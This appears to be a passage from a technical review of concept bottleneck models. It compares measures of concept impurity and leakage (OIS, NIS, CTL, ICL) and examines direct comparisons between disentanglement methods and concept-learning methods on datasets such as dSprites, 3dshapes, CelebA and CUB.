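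A score for one concept can legitimately predict another concept. If 80% of the red objects in a dataset are spheres but only 50% of the other objects are, even the true label for "red" gives some information about shape. *Impurity* is the information about other concepts that a representation contains beyond what the true labels give. *Leakage* is information about the task that the representation contains but the concept values don't express.

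Impurity and leakage can each occur without the other. If the "red" score also encodes "sphere", it is impure, but it gives the label predictor no new information when the concept scores already include a correct "sphere" score. If the "red" score instead encodes the background colour, which no concept describes, it can leak task information without revealing any other concept. Parisini and colleagues call both problems leakage, and distinguish *interconcept* leakage from *concepts-task* leakage.

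### The purity matrix and OIS

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure impurity by comparing each learned representation with the true label of the same concept. For every pair of concepts $i$ and $j$, they train a *probe*, a small neural network that predicts the true value of concept $j$ from the representation of concept $i$ alone. Entry $(i,j)$ of the *purity matrix* $\pi(\hat c, c)$ is the probe's AUC on new images. The *oracle matrix* $\pi(c, c)$ comes from the same procedure with true labels in place of learned representations. For $k$ concepts, the oracle impurity score is

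$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\|\pi(\hat c, c) - \pi(c, c)\big\|_F,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 0 means that the matrices are equal, and 1 is the maximum.

For example, take two independent concepts, "red" and "sphere", with these matrices:

$$\pi(c,c) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \pi(\hat c,c) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

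The "red" representation predicts "sphere" with an AUC of 0.8 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. The squared differences sum to 0.0025 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.1125, whose square root is 0.335. Since 2/k = 1, the OIS is also 0.335.

Most of this score comes from the 0.8, but 11% of the sum comes from the diagonal, where the representations predict their own concepts imperfectly. OIS therefore counts missing information as well as unwanted information. If the representations of five independent concepts contained no information, their OIS would be 0.45, even though nothing in them would be impure. The purity matrix shows which problem a model has, so papers should report it with the score.

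OIS also depends on the number of concepts, k. If one concept's representation fully reveals one other independent concept and everything else is perfect, OIS is 1/k, which is 0.5 for two concepts and 0.009 for the 112 concepts of CUB. Scores from datasets with different numbers of concepts therefore aren't comparable.

### Information spread over several representations

OIS tests one representation at a time. It would miss two codes that reveal the shape only in combination, like the two coin flips that determine it by matching or differing. The niche impurity score (NIS) covers such cases:

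1. For each concept, find the representations whose absolute correlation with it exceeds a threshold β. These form the concept's *niche*.
2. Hide the niche from a classifier and measure the AUC with which it predicts the concept from the remaining representations, the niche's complement.
3. Average the AUC over all concepts, repeat for thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and take the area under the resulting curve.

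A NIS of 0.5 means the complements carry no information about the concepts, and 1 means they predict every concept perfectly. In the coin-flip example, neither code correlates with the shape, so both belong to the complement, where the classifier can combine them.

NIS does not subtract an oracle baseline. If the true concepts are correlated, the complement of a concept's niche can predict that concept through the correlation, which raises NIS even for a pure representation.

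### Codes built to be impure

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built two sets of codes by formula to check whether these scores detect impurity. They started with 3,000 vectors of five yes-or-no concepts, whose underlying Gaussian variables had correlations of 0.25. In the pure set, each code is a random number between 0.95 and 1 if its concept is true, and between 0 and 0.05 if the concept is false.

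In the impure set, each of these two intervals is divided into 16 narrow bands, one for every combination of the other four concepts. For an image with concepts (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), the first code lies in the upper interval because the first concept is true. The other four values, 0110, are the binary form of 6, so the code lies in band 6, between 0.9688 and 0.9719. If the fifth concept were also true, the code would lie in band 7, between 0.9719 and 0.9750. Any one code therefore determines all five concepts.

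| Score, in percent | Pure codes | Impure codes |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is better) | 4.7 | 22.6 |
| NIS (lower is better) | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| SAP (higher is better) | 48.7 | 48.8 |
| MIG (higher is better) | 99.93 | 99.93 |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99 | 99.50 |

OIS clearly separates the two sets, while MIG doesn't separate them at all. Their DCI scores differ by only half a percentage point, far too little to suggest that every code reveals every concept.

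MIG failed because of the estimator's settings, not because of how MIG is defined. The researchers estimated mutual information with a histogram of 20 bins. If the bins divide the range from 0 to 1 equally, each is 0.05 wide, so all 16 bands of an interval fall into one bin and the pure and impure codes look the same. With 320 bins, each band would have its own bin, all five codes would be equally informative about every concept, and MIG would fall to about 0.

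DCI has a different problem. Its predictor has access to all five codes, and each concept's own code separates true from false with a single threshold. The narrow bands in the other codes add little to the prediction, so the predictor assigns them almost no importance.

The difference in NIS is small because the pure codes already score 66%. The other four true labels together predict a concept with an AUC of about 0.65, which alone would produce a NIS of about 63%. Most of the pure codes' score therefore reflects legitimate correlation between the true labels.

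### Impurity in trained models

The constructed codes show what the scores can detect, but a network may never learn codes like them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore also trained CBMs under conditions that should raise or lower their purity.

One experiment varied the sizes of the concept predictor and the label predictor on TabularToy, a dataset with three independent concepts and seven input numbers. The task is to decide whether at least two of the concepts are true. Making either network smaller raised the OIS and lowered concept accuracy, and the concept predictor's size mattered more. Imperfect prediction of a concept raises OIS even if no other information enters its representation. The increase therefore shows that small networks learned worse representations, but not how much of the change was impurity.

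The experiment with dSprites backgrounds that usually matched the class avoids this problem, because the two CBMs predicted the concepts about equally well. The CBM trained on the altered images had significantly higher OIS and NIS than the one trained on the originals, which supports the explanation that its concept scores also encoded the background.

OIS can detect this shortcut because the class depends on the concepts, so a score that encodes the class also gives information about other concepts. A background unrelated to any listed concept would leave the off-diagonal entries of the purity matrix unchanged, even if the label predictor relied on it.

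### Measures from information theory

Parisini and colleagues measure task information directly. For concept $i$, the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the learned score, $c_i$ the true concept and $y$ the task label. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts. It takes the mutual information between two learned scores, normalised by their entropies, and subtracts the corresponding value for the two true concepts. Both scores ignore negative differences, so unlike OIS they don't count missing information as leakage.

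Suppose two independent concepts are each true for half of the images, and the class is 1 if at least one of them is true. The first concept's true value provides 38% of the information needed to determine the class. If the model's score for the first concept also fully encodes the second, the score provides 100%, and its CTL is 0.62.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the task information in all the scores together that the true concepts don't already supply:

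$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

One way to estimate leakage is to train two classifiers to predict the task label, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts plus the learned scores. The estimate is the first classifier's average log loss on new data minus the second's. If the losses are 0.9 and 0.6 nats, for example, the estimate is 0.3 nats.

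In the example with two concepts, CTL is 0.62 but the measure of Makonnen and colleagues is 0, because the true concepts determine the class completely and the scores cannot add any information about it. Their measure is also 0 on any other dataset whose class is an exact function of the concepts, which includes the usual dSprites and 3dshapes tasks. It would be 0 for both of the 3dshapes models at the start, although one of them clearly depended on more than the concept values. CTL is therefore more useful on these benchmarks, while the measure of Makonnen and colleagues suits tasks where the concept list is incomplete.

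Neither measure has been fully tested. Makonnen and colleagues built datasets with varying amounts of information leaking into the scores, and their estimates mostly rose and fell as expected. This shows that the estimates usually move in the right direction, but not that their values are accurate. In a preliminary experiment with trained CBMs, leakage fell as λ increased, also as expected.

Parisini and colleagues trained CBMs with many values of λ and correlated each leakage score with how much task accuracy fell when true concepts replaced all the predicted ones. Across eight settings, the correlation was 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and −0.06 to 0.82 for OIS. CTL had the higher correlation in all eight, but the two were almost equal on 3dshapes with independent concepts (0.84 and 0.82). ICL did slightly worse than OIS in three settings, so the evidence for replacing OIS with ICL as a measure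 of impurity is weaker than the evidence for adding CTL. The fall in accuracy is also an imperfect reference for leakage because, as Parisini and colleagues point out, a model can leak and still lose no accuracy when true concepts replace its own.

They also criticise OIS for being well above zero in *hard* CBMs, which pass only yes-or-no values to a separately trained label predictor and which they think cannot leak. But Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found leakage in hard models too, though it was weaker. Some of the OIS may come from ordinary prediction errors, which lower the diagonal of the purity matrix, and from random variation. A typical error of 0.02 in every AUC produces an OIS of 0.04, however many concepts there are.

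### Do CBMs have a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective. A CBM's loss trains each score to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding other information. In principle, a score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

Their alternative, the minimal CBM (MCBM), adds this penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the raw score towards +3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The probabilities 0.93 and 0.97 correspond to raw scores of 2.6 and 3.5, so this noise would largely hide the difference between them.

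The leakage test left some factors or attributes off the concept list and measured how much the representation reduced uncertainty about them, beyond what the listed concepts could. For 3dshapes, the task was to name the object's shape, with only object hue and scale as concepts. The columns for unlisted information give the average reduction in uncertainty, taken over floor and wall hue for 3dshapes. CIFAR-10 contains everyday photographs in ten classes.

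| Model | 3dshapes: unlisted information | 3dshapes: task accuracy | CIFAR-10: unlisted information | CIFAR-10: task accuracy | CUB: unlisted information | CUB: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 18.1% | 100.0% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| MCBM, weak penalty | 2.5% | 100.0% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| MCBM, medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 70.8% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
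| MCBM, strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The standard CBM's result on 3dshapes supports this argument. Object hue and scale give no information about shape in the dataset, yet the model classified every shape correctly. With a strong penalty, accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes.

The weakly penalised model had lost most of its information about floor and wall hue but still named every shape correctly, so its scores must have encoded the shape. A low value for the factors that researchers chose to check therefore doesn't rule out leakage of other information.

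Concept scores can also leak information that is not useful for the task. The standard CBM's scores removed 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, which doesn't help to identify the shape. On photographs, the penalty had much less effect than on 3dshapes, and even its strongest setting removed little of the unlisted information from the CIFAR-10 model.

Almudévar and colleagues also found that OIS ranked the models much as their own measure did, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90 on five datasets. This seems to contradict Parisini and colleagues, who found OIS too noisy to distinguish models. One possible explanation is that OIS is reliable only for large differences in leakage, and the MCBMs and standard CBMs differed much more than the CBMs that Parisini and colleagues compared.

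In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise the total information that the concepts contain about the image, and report less leakage and higher accuracy. On CUB, one version of their penalty raised the accuracy of a jointly trained concept bottleneck model (CBM) from 70.8% to 72.7%. The accuracy gains were less consistent on the animal photographs of AwA2, where a hard CBM fell from 83.6% to 82.3%.

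The different penalties may explain why accuracy rose here but often fell in the MCBM experiments. MCBM penalises everything in a concept's score that the concept doesn't explain, including information useful for the task. The penalty of Galliamov and colleagues discourages information about the image but rewards information about the task. This objective doesn't specifically exclude a score that also encodes the class, because such a score would need few details of the image and would predict the task well. Higher accuracy after such training is therefore not evidence of less leakage.

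### Looking inside the concept predictor

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025, revised 2026) examine the layers that precede the concept scores. A convolutional network contains many *filters*, each of which responds to a particular visual pattern. Huang and colleagues sort the filters of one layer into 16 groups by how similar their responses are, and calculate each filter's correlation with every concept. *Group coherence* is high if the filters in a group mainly follow the same concept. *Concept coverage* is high if most of the filters relevant to a concept are in one group. The *concept integrity score* is the square root of the product of coherence and coverage.

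On CUB, a CEM had higher concept and task accuracy than a CBM but a lower integrity score (0.36 against 0.50). The CEM's groups were more coherent, but the filters for each concept were spread over more groups. On CelebA, the CEM had a slightly higher integrity score. These figures come from a single training run, so they can't establish a difference between the two methods.

Integrity also differs from purity. Two CBMs with the same filters but different later layers would have the same integrity score, even if only one leaked task information through its concept scores. The integrity score may help explain where a problem begins, but it can't replace a test of the representation that the label predictor uses.

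### Can leakage be useful?

Few concept lists contain everything a task requires. Parisini and colleagues removed some concepts from each of their datasets and trained flexible classifiers on the true values of the rest. With four of the six 3dshapes concepts, accuracy fell from 100% to 65.5%. With 22 of the 112 CUB concepts, it fell to 83.6%. CBMs trained on the shortened lists with little weight on the concepts largely kept their task accuracy, because their concept scores encoded the missing information.

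The argument for accepting some leakage is that when a concept list is incomplete and a user mainly wants correct predictions, a model that uses information outside the list is better than one that ignores it. CEMs allow this by design. Even Parisini and colleagues, who warn against leakage in high-risk settings, accept that some may be tolerable when the model relies mostly on the concepts themselves. Impurity can also make a model more robust, because information about "sphere" in the "red" score can compensate for a wrong "sphere" score.

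The objection to leakage is that it can mislead people who read or correct the scores. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the concepts don't cover. If the model encodes signs of spread in the tumour-grade score, its recommendation may improve. But a doctor who corrects the grade would also unknowingly change the information about spread that the label predictor receives.

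Researchers can instead add a separate, unnamed channel for the missing information. The concept scores can then keep their meaning, and users can see that the model also relies on something else. But a model may send nearly everything through the unnamed channel, so researchers would still have to measure how much of the accuracy depends on it. That is easier than finding the same information inside scores labelled "red" or "tumour grade".

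The argument that leakage is useful therefore supports giving a model extra information, but not necessarily through the concept scores. When the concept list is complete, as on 3dshapes, leakage isn't needed for accuracy.

### What the measures depend on

Most of the scores depend on a probe or another estimator. In the test with constructed codes, a perfect probe could have recovered every concept from any code, giving an OIS of about 75%. The measured value was 22.6% because the small networks used as probes recovered only part of the information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that OIS was stable on dSprites once the probes had at least 32 hidden units, but that result covers only two trained CBMs and may not hold for other ways of encoding information. A low OIS therefore means that little impurity was detectable with the kind of probe used.

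The classifiers of Makonnen and colleagues have a similar weakness, and some of their estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. Gradient-boosted trees gave the most reliable results and random forests the least reliable. Parisini and colleagues avoid training a network by estimating information from distances between neighbouring data points. Because these estimates depend on the number of dimensions, the researchers could not compare a CEM's vectors with single true labels and had to leave out the subtraction that defines CTL.

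OIS, CTL and ICL also require each representation to have a known concept. For VAEs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues match the code and concept with the highest AUC, remove both, and repeat. The choice can change the score considerably. Suppose two concepts are independent and the probes give these AUCs:

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code A | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Code B | 0.85 | 0.55 |

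The procedure matches A to concept 1 and leaves B for concept 2, which gives an OIS of 0.70. The opposite matching gives 0.49 for the same codes. Anyone comparing VAEs and CBMs should therefore check whether the conclusion holds under another matching rule. NIS and Makonnen and colleagues' measure don't need this step, since they use sets of representations.

All these measures assume the concept labels are correct. If a model looked up the class-level labels of each CUB species, its concept scores would contain the same information as the labels, and OIS, CTL and ICL would all be close to zero. Only a test that changes the image, such as blurring the wings, could detect the shortcut.

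## What the direct comparisons have found

Five studies published between 2021 and 2025 are relevant to how disentanglement and concept-learning methods compare. Kazhdan and colleagues and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained both kinds of method on the same synthetic images. Marconato and colleagues, and later Sinha, Xiong and Zhang in *CoLiDR* (2024), put a VAE inside a concept model and compared the result with an ordinary CBM. Debole, Passerini and colleagues, in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), used disentanglement scores to compare CBMs trained on human labels with CBMs trained on labels from other neural networks.

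| Study | Images | Same concept labels for each method | Same encoder | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazhdan and colleagues | reduced dSprites and 3dshapes | CBM and Ada-MLVAE only | not stated | not stated |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | dSprites and 3dshapes, with and without correlated factors | no, by design | all except concept whitening | 5 |
| Marconato and colleagues | dSprites, MPI3D, CelebA | yes | yes | 7 on CelebA |
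| Sinha and colleagues | dSprites, 3dshapes, CelebA, AwA2 | yes | yes | not stated |
| Debole and colleagues | 3dshapes, CelebA, CUB | no, by design | two of five models | 5 |

### How many labels each family needs

Kazhdan and colleagues trained a CBM and the pair-based Ada-MLVAE on smaller and smaller labelled sets and measured the average accuracy over all concepts. Both methods needed labels for almost 40% of the training images to get above 60% accuracy. The CBM made better use of its labels overall.

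An accuracy of 60% is well above chance. Each concept kept its separate values (up to 16 for position), so guessing would average 15% over the five dSprites factors and 21% over the six 3dshapes factors.

The 40% is more misleading, because the researchers had shrunk both datasets. It corresponds to at most 14,700 labelled images in dSprites and 5,600 in 3dshapes. Marconato and colleagues found that both a CBM and a GlanceNet reached high alignment on dSprites with labels for only 1% of the training images, but they used the full dataset, so 1% was about 5,900 images. The two dSprites percentages therefore differ by a factor of 40, but the numbers of labelled images by a factor of only about 2.5. Even the comparison by number of images is rough, because the studies used different scores.

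The CBM and the VAE had the same number of labels but used them differently. The CBM learned to predict the concepts, which is also what the test measured, and Kazhdan and colleagues think this explains its lead. The VAE learned to reconstruct pairs of images, and a gradient-boosted tree then predicted the concepts from its codes. A tree splits on one code at a time, so it needs many splits, and therefore many labels, to follow a boundary that runs diagonally across two codes. Low accuracy could mean that the VAE had lost a concept, mixed it with another, or stored it in a form that is hard for a tree to use. Training the same kind of tree on a hidden layer of the CBM would have made the two readouts more comparable.

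The VAE may also have had too few images. According to the paper, both models trained on the reduced labelled sets, so the VAE apparently had fewer images as well as fewer labels. In practice, it could also have trained on all the unlabelled images. The experiment therefore supports choosing a CBM when every available image has labels, but it doesn't show which method is better when labels are scarce and images are plentiful.

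### Concepts that a method misses

Kazhdan and colleagues compared CME, which used 500 labelled images, to a CBM trained on all the labels, which they treated as an upper limit. The gap between the two methods therefore reflects both the difference in method and a very large difference in the number of labels.

CME's concept accuracy fell across the three tasks. It had the same number of labels each time and always predicted the task label accurately, so the original network had probably discarded concepts it didn't need. In that case, more labels wouldn't help CME recover those concepts, because the hidden layer no longer contains them.

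VAEs tend to miss different concepts, those that change few pixels. Kazhdan and colleagues call a concept *loud* if it changes the image a lot and *quiet* if it changes it little. To test the effect of loudness, they made two versions of dSprites, each with four horizontal and four vertical positions. Neighbouring positions were ten steps apart on the original grid in one version and one step apart in the other.

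With the widely spaced positions, the VAE learned the other three concepts (shape, size and rotation) much less well. The CBM was far less sensitive to the change. The VAE had the same kind of readout in both versions, so the readout can't explain why it did worse.

In another experiment, each dSprites shape had one of two colours. The first colour was always green, and the second was purple, blue or turquoise. With each colour channel scaled from 0 to 1, their distances from green are 1.73, 1.41 and 0.85. Accuracy on the colour concept depended strongly on the pair, although a person could easily tell the colours apart in all three pairs.

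The training objectives explain the difference between the methods. A CBM has a separate error term for each concept, so confusing two rotations adds about as much to its error as confusing two positions. A VAE sums its error over pixels, so a shape in the wrong place adds far more than a shape at a slightly wrong angle. This agrees with measurements by Michlo and colleagues, who found that changing position in dSprites had more than three times the effect on pixel distance that changing rotation did. A benchmark that reports only average concept accuracy would not show which concepts a VAE has missed.

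### Which representations are purest

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared eight methods on dSprites and 3dshapes using their two impurity scores, OIS, which measures impurity within single representations, and NIS, which measures impurity spread across several. They trained each method with five seeds, first on data with independent factors and then on data with strongly correlated factors.

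| Methods | Supervision | OIS | NIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | concept and task labels | lowest | lowest |
| Concept whitening | example images for each concept, task labels | as high as the unsupervised methods, or higher | lower than the VAEs |
| CCD, SENN | task labels | higher than some VAEs; CCD lower than SENN | CCD lower than SENN |
| VAE, β-VAE | none | lower than the pair-trained VAEs | higher than the pair-trained VAEs |
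| Ada-GVAE, Ada-MLVAE | image pairs | higher than the unsupervised VAEs | lower than the unsupervised VAEs |

The ranking was the same whether the factors were independent or correlated. A small network could predict the task label about equally well from any of the eight representations, so differences in task accuracy don't explain the ranking.

The CBM's first place is the most secure result because it holds for both scores. But the researchers tested two versions each of the CBM and concept whitening, and ranked only the purer version of each. They chose a CBM with probabilities in its bottleneck over one with raw scores, and a concept whitening model with one number per concept over one with a map of activations. They did not preselect the VAEs in this way, and they ran β-VAE only with β = 10. The CBM might not have led so clearly if they had used the version with raw scores.

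The VAEs also had little room for information beyond the concepts, because their encoder had the same architecture as the CBM's. The CBM's last layer has one output per concept, which implies that the VAEs had five codes for dSprites and six for 3dshapes. This makes the representations equal in size, but a VAE will run short of codes if it stores each hue as a circle, which takes two codes.

Concept whitening's high OIS is more surprising, because the method uses concept labels and builds its axes to be uncorrelated. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that explicit supervision doesn't guarantee purity. The training set-up is another possible cause. All the methods trained for 100 epochs, but concept whitening used batches of 256 images to get better statistics while the others used batches of 32, so it made only an eighth as many updates. It also had a different encoder. Since OIS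 also counts missing information, a model that hadn't finished learning would look impure. The result is a good reason to test concept whitening for impurity, but showing that the method itself is at fault would require a longer training run or the separate entries of the purity matrix.

### Why image pairs help on one score and hurt on the other

The pair-trained VAEs did worse than the unsupervised ones on OIS but better on NIS. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues explain the OIS result by suggesting that pair-trained VAEs spread each concept over many codes, and the NIS result by suggesting that they are more disentangled, but these explanations are hard to reconcile. A test in their appendix points to a simpler explanation, that the pair-trained VAEs' codes contain less information about the concepts. A classifier given all the codes together predicted the concepts less well from the pair-trained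 VAEs than from the unsupervised ones.

When the codes lose information about the concepts, OIS gets worse because the codes predict their own concepts less well. NIS improves, however, because there is less information anywhere for the classifier to find.

An example shows that this alone can reverse a ranking. Take two models with five codes for five independent concepts. In both models, each code carries information about its own concept and no other, so neither model is impure. In model A, each code predicts its concept with an AUC of $a = 0.80$, and in model B with $a = 0.65$. The only errors in the purity matrix are on the diagonal, so

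$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{5}\sqrt{5(1-a)^2} = \frac{2(1-a)}{\sqrt{5}},$$

which is 0.18 for A and 0.31 for B.

For NIS, let $r$ be the correlation between a code and its concept. While the threshold is below $r$, the code is in the niche and hidden from the classifier, which can only guess (AUC 0.5). Above $r$, the niche is empty and the classifier sees the code (AUC $a$). Averaging over all thresholds gives

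$$\mathrm{NIS} = 0.5\,r + a(1-r).$$

If the codes follow a normal distribution with equal variance for true and false concepts, $r$ is about 0.51 for A and 0.26 for B. NIS is then 0.65 for A and 0.61 for B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for its own concept | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| OIS (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| NIS (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Neither model mixes any concepts, yet Model B scores worse on OIS and better on NIS, as the pair-trained VAEs do. The real models may also have mixed concepts, but the reversal is not evidence that they did. Reporting the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of the purity matrix separately would show how much of each score comes from missing information.

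Two differences in training could explain why the pair-trained VAEs captured less information about the factors. The two images in each pair had to share at least one factor but could differ in all the others. Träuble and colleagues often reached a perfect DCI score with pairs that differed in exactly one factor, which is much stronger supervision. The pair-trained VAEs also had two thirds as many pairs as the other methods had images, so at the same batch size and number of epochs they received a third fewer updates. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered, and the ranking shouldn't count as evidence against weak supervision in general.

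### Adding a VAE to a concept model

A GlanceNet is trained on the same concept labels as a CBM but must also reconstruct the image. It divides its codes into those that represent named concepts and those that serve only for reconstruction, and its label predictor uses only the first group. Its prior has a separate Gaussian for each class instead of one distribution for all images.

Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with jointly trained CBMs that had the same encoder and the same number of codes. They varied the share of training images with concept labels from 1% to 100%, which gave fifteen cases across three datasets. They used a version of DCI based on linear regression to measure alignment, which they define more strictly than disentanglement.

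GlanceNets had better alignment in 13 of the 15 cases, with similar task accuracy in 14. The advantage reached 15 percentage points on dSprites and was at least 8 on MPI3D. On CelebA it was almost 8 points with all the labels but disappeared when labels were scarce. With labels for 1% of the faces, neither model learned the concepts well.

This is the best-controlled of the five comparisons because the two models used the same labels and encoder but different objectives. When few images have concept labels, a GlanceNet can also learn from reconstructing the rest, while a CBM can learn only from their task labels. But GlanceNets also led when every image had concept labels, so this doesn't fully explain their lead.

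The evidence is weaker in two respects. The researchers repeated the training with different seeds only for CelebA, because they found the results on the other datasets very stable. They also restricted CelebA to the ten attributes that CBMs predicted best, such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling". This favored the CBM but left CelebA's harder attributes untested.

The improvement probably didn't come from a stronger push towards independent codes, because GlanceNets aligned best with β close to 1, the value in an ordinary VAE. Marconato and colleagues attribute this to the concept labels, which already indicate which codes the model should use.

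To prevent leakage, GlanceNets also reject an image if they reconstruct it badly or if its codes lie far from those of every known class. To test this, the researchers trained models on handwritten 4s and 5s only, then tried to tell from the two concept scores whether other digits were odd or even. They defined leakage as twice the distance between the accuracy and 50%. In a similar test on dSprites, they trained models on shapes near the centre, then tried to infer the position of shapes elsewhere.

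| Model | Leakage on digits | Leakage on dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without the rejection step | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | about 2% | close to 0% |

Without rejection, the GlanceNet leaked at least as much as the CBM, so better alignment did not reduce leakage. Rejection lowers the measured leakage by withholding predictions, but the concept scores still contain the extra information. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits, and the researchers gave each rejected image a random label, which contributes no leakage. If the other 15% had leaked at the original rate of 30%, the total would have been 4.5%, not far from the measured 2%.

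The experiment didn't include the natural control, a CBM with the same rejection step. The step also can't help with leakage in ordinary images, such as the information about shape that a CBM's "red" score can contain, because those images look like the training data and the model would accept them.

### Building concepts from several codes

GlanceNets match each concept to one code. Sinha and colleagues object that many concepts combine several factors, and that several concepts can share a factor. "Black hair" and "blonde hair", for example, both depend on where the hair is and differ only in its colour. Giving each concept its own independent code leaves out what they share.

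CoLiDR first trains a VAE with 64 codes (512 for photographs). A small network transforms each code separately, and a linear layer combines the results into concept scores. Another set of networks is trained to recover the original codes from the concepts, which discourages the model from losing information. A linear predictor then uses the named concepts to predict the task label.

The researchers built their own versions of a CBM and a GlanceNet for comparison, leaving out the GlanceNet's rejection step. The table gives the task accuracy and concept error of the main version of CoLiDR. Concept error is the root-mean-square error for dSprites and 3dshapes, and the proportion of wrong concept predictions for CelebA and AwA2.

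| Dataset | Task accuracy: CBM | GlanceNet | CoLiDR | Concept error: CBM | GlanceNet | CoLiDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.924 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.069 |
| 3dshapes | 0.913 | 0.915 | 0.916 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| CelebA | 0.828 | 0.814 | 0.828 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| AwA2 | 0.531 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

CoLiDR beat the CBM by 0.003 on one of the four datasets and by 0.005 on another, tied with it on CelebA and lost to it on AwA2, although Sinha and colleagues write that CoLiDR outperforms the CBM on three. The paper reports no repeated runs, so leads this small could easily come from the random seed. The three methods therefore seem about equally accurate, except on the animal photographs of AwA2, where the CBM had the highest task accuracy. The researchers suggest this may be because noisy images and limited training data make it hard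 for a VAE to learn useful codes. The CBM also had the lowest concept error, which they attribute to its learning concepts without a disentanglement penalty.

The results also don't show that disentanglement helped. The paper reports no disentanglement score for the codes. The main version of CoLiDR used the best values of β, which were 0.025 for the synthetic datasets and 0.000025 or less for the photographs. It therefore encouraged independent codes much less than the paper's β = 1 version, which was slightly less accurate on three of the four datasets.

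CoLiDR did better than the CBM in a test of which image regions influence the models' outputs. The test used Grad-CAM to highlight the most influential regions and measured how much they overlapped with reference regions for the concept. For 20 easily visible CelebA concepts, the overlap was 0.31 for the CBM, 0.74 for CoLiDR's two most important codes and 0.71 for its five most important. This suggests that some of CoLiDR's codes respond to the right part of a face. But the test compared the CBM's complete concept score with a few selected CoLiDR codes, and CoLiDR's own concept scores also depend on the codes left out.

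### Replacing expert labels with generated ones

Concept labels are expensive, so some recent CBMs get them from a vision-language model. Debole and colleagues compared four of these CBMs with an ordinary CBM trained on labels from humans or the data generator. LaBo and LF-CBM use CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text description. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, which finds described objects in an image. The fourth, called Naïve, uses yes-or-no answers from LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about pictures.

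All five models used the same list of concepts for each dataset. The tasks were to detect a red pill in 3dshapes, predict a celebrity's gender in CelebA and name the bird species in CUB. The table gives the disentanglement score from DCI and a leakage score, both averaged over five runs.

| Model | 3dshapes: DCI | 3dshapes: leakage | CelebA: DCI | CelebA: leakage | CUB: DCI | CUB: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
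| CBM | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Naïve | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| LF-CBM | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The ordinary CBM had the highest DCI score on every dataset. The clearest comparison is with Naïve, because the two models used the same type of encoder and label predictor and differed mainly in their labels. Replacing the labels lowered DCI from 0.99 to 0.20 on 3dshapes, from 0.74 to 0.39 on CelebA and from 0.75 to 0.27 on CUB. The other models also differ in their image networks and in how they limit the number of concepts per prediction, so their scores can't be attributed to the labels alone.

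The generated labels were worst on the simplest images. When LLaVA-Phi3 marked a concept as present, it was right 92% of the time on CUB, 69% on CelebA and 13% on 3dshapes. The 42 concepts for 3dshapes are probably one for each value of hue, size and shape. If so, about 12% of the true labels are positive, and marking concepts at random would be right almost as often. Debole and colleagues suggest that the labels are poor because the synthetic scenes look unlike anything in the vision-language models' training data. A dataset that suits VAEs particularly well can therefore be especially hard for another kind of method. These results come from fairly small vision-language models, and stronger ones could produce much better labels.

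Some models predicted the task well despite low concept scores. On 3dshapes, LF-CBM reached an F1 score of 0.96 on the task, close to the ordinary CBM's 0.99, although its concept score was 0.31 and the CBM's was 0.99. (F1 combines a classifier's precision and recall, and its best value is 1.) On CelebA, every model scored at least 0.95 on the task, while the concept scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.75.

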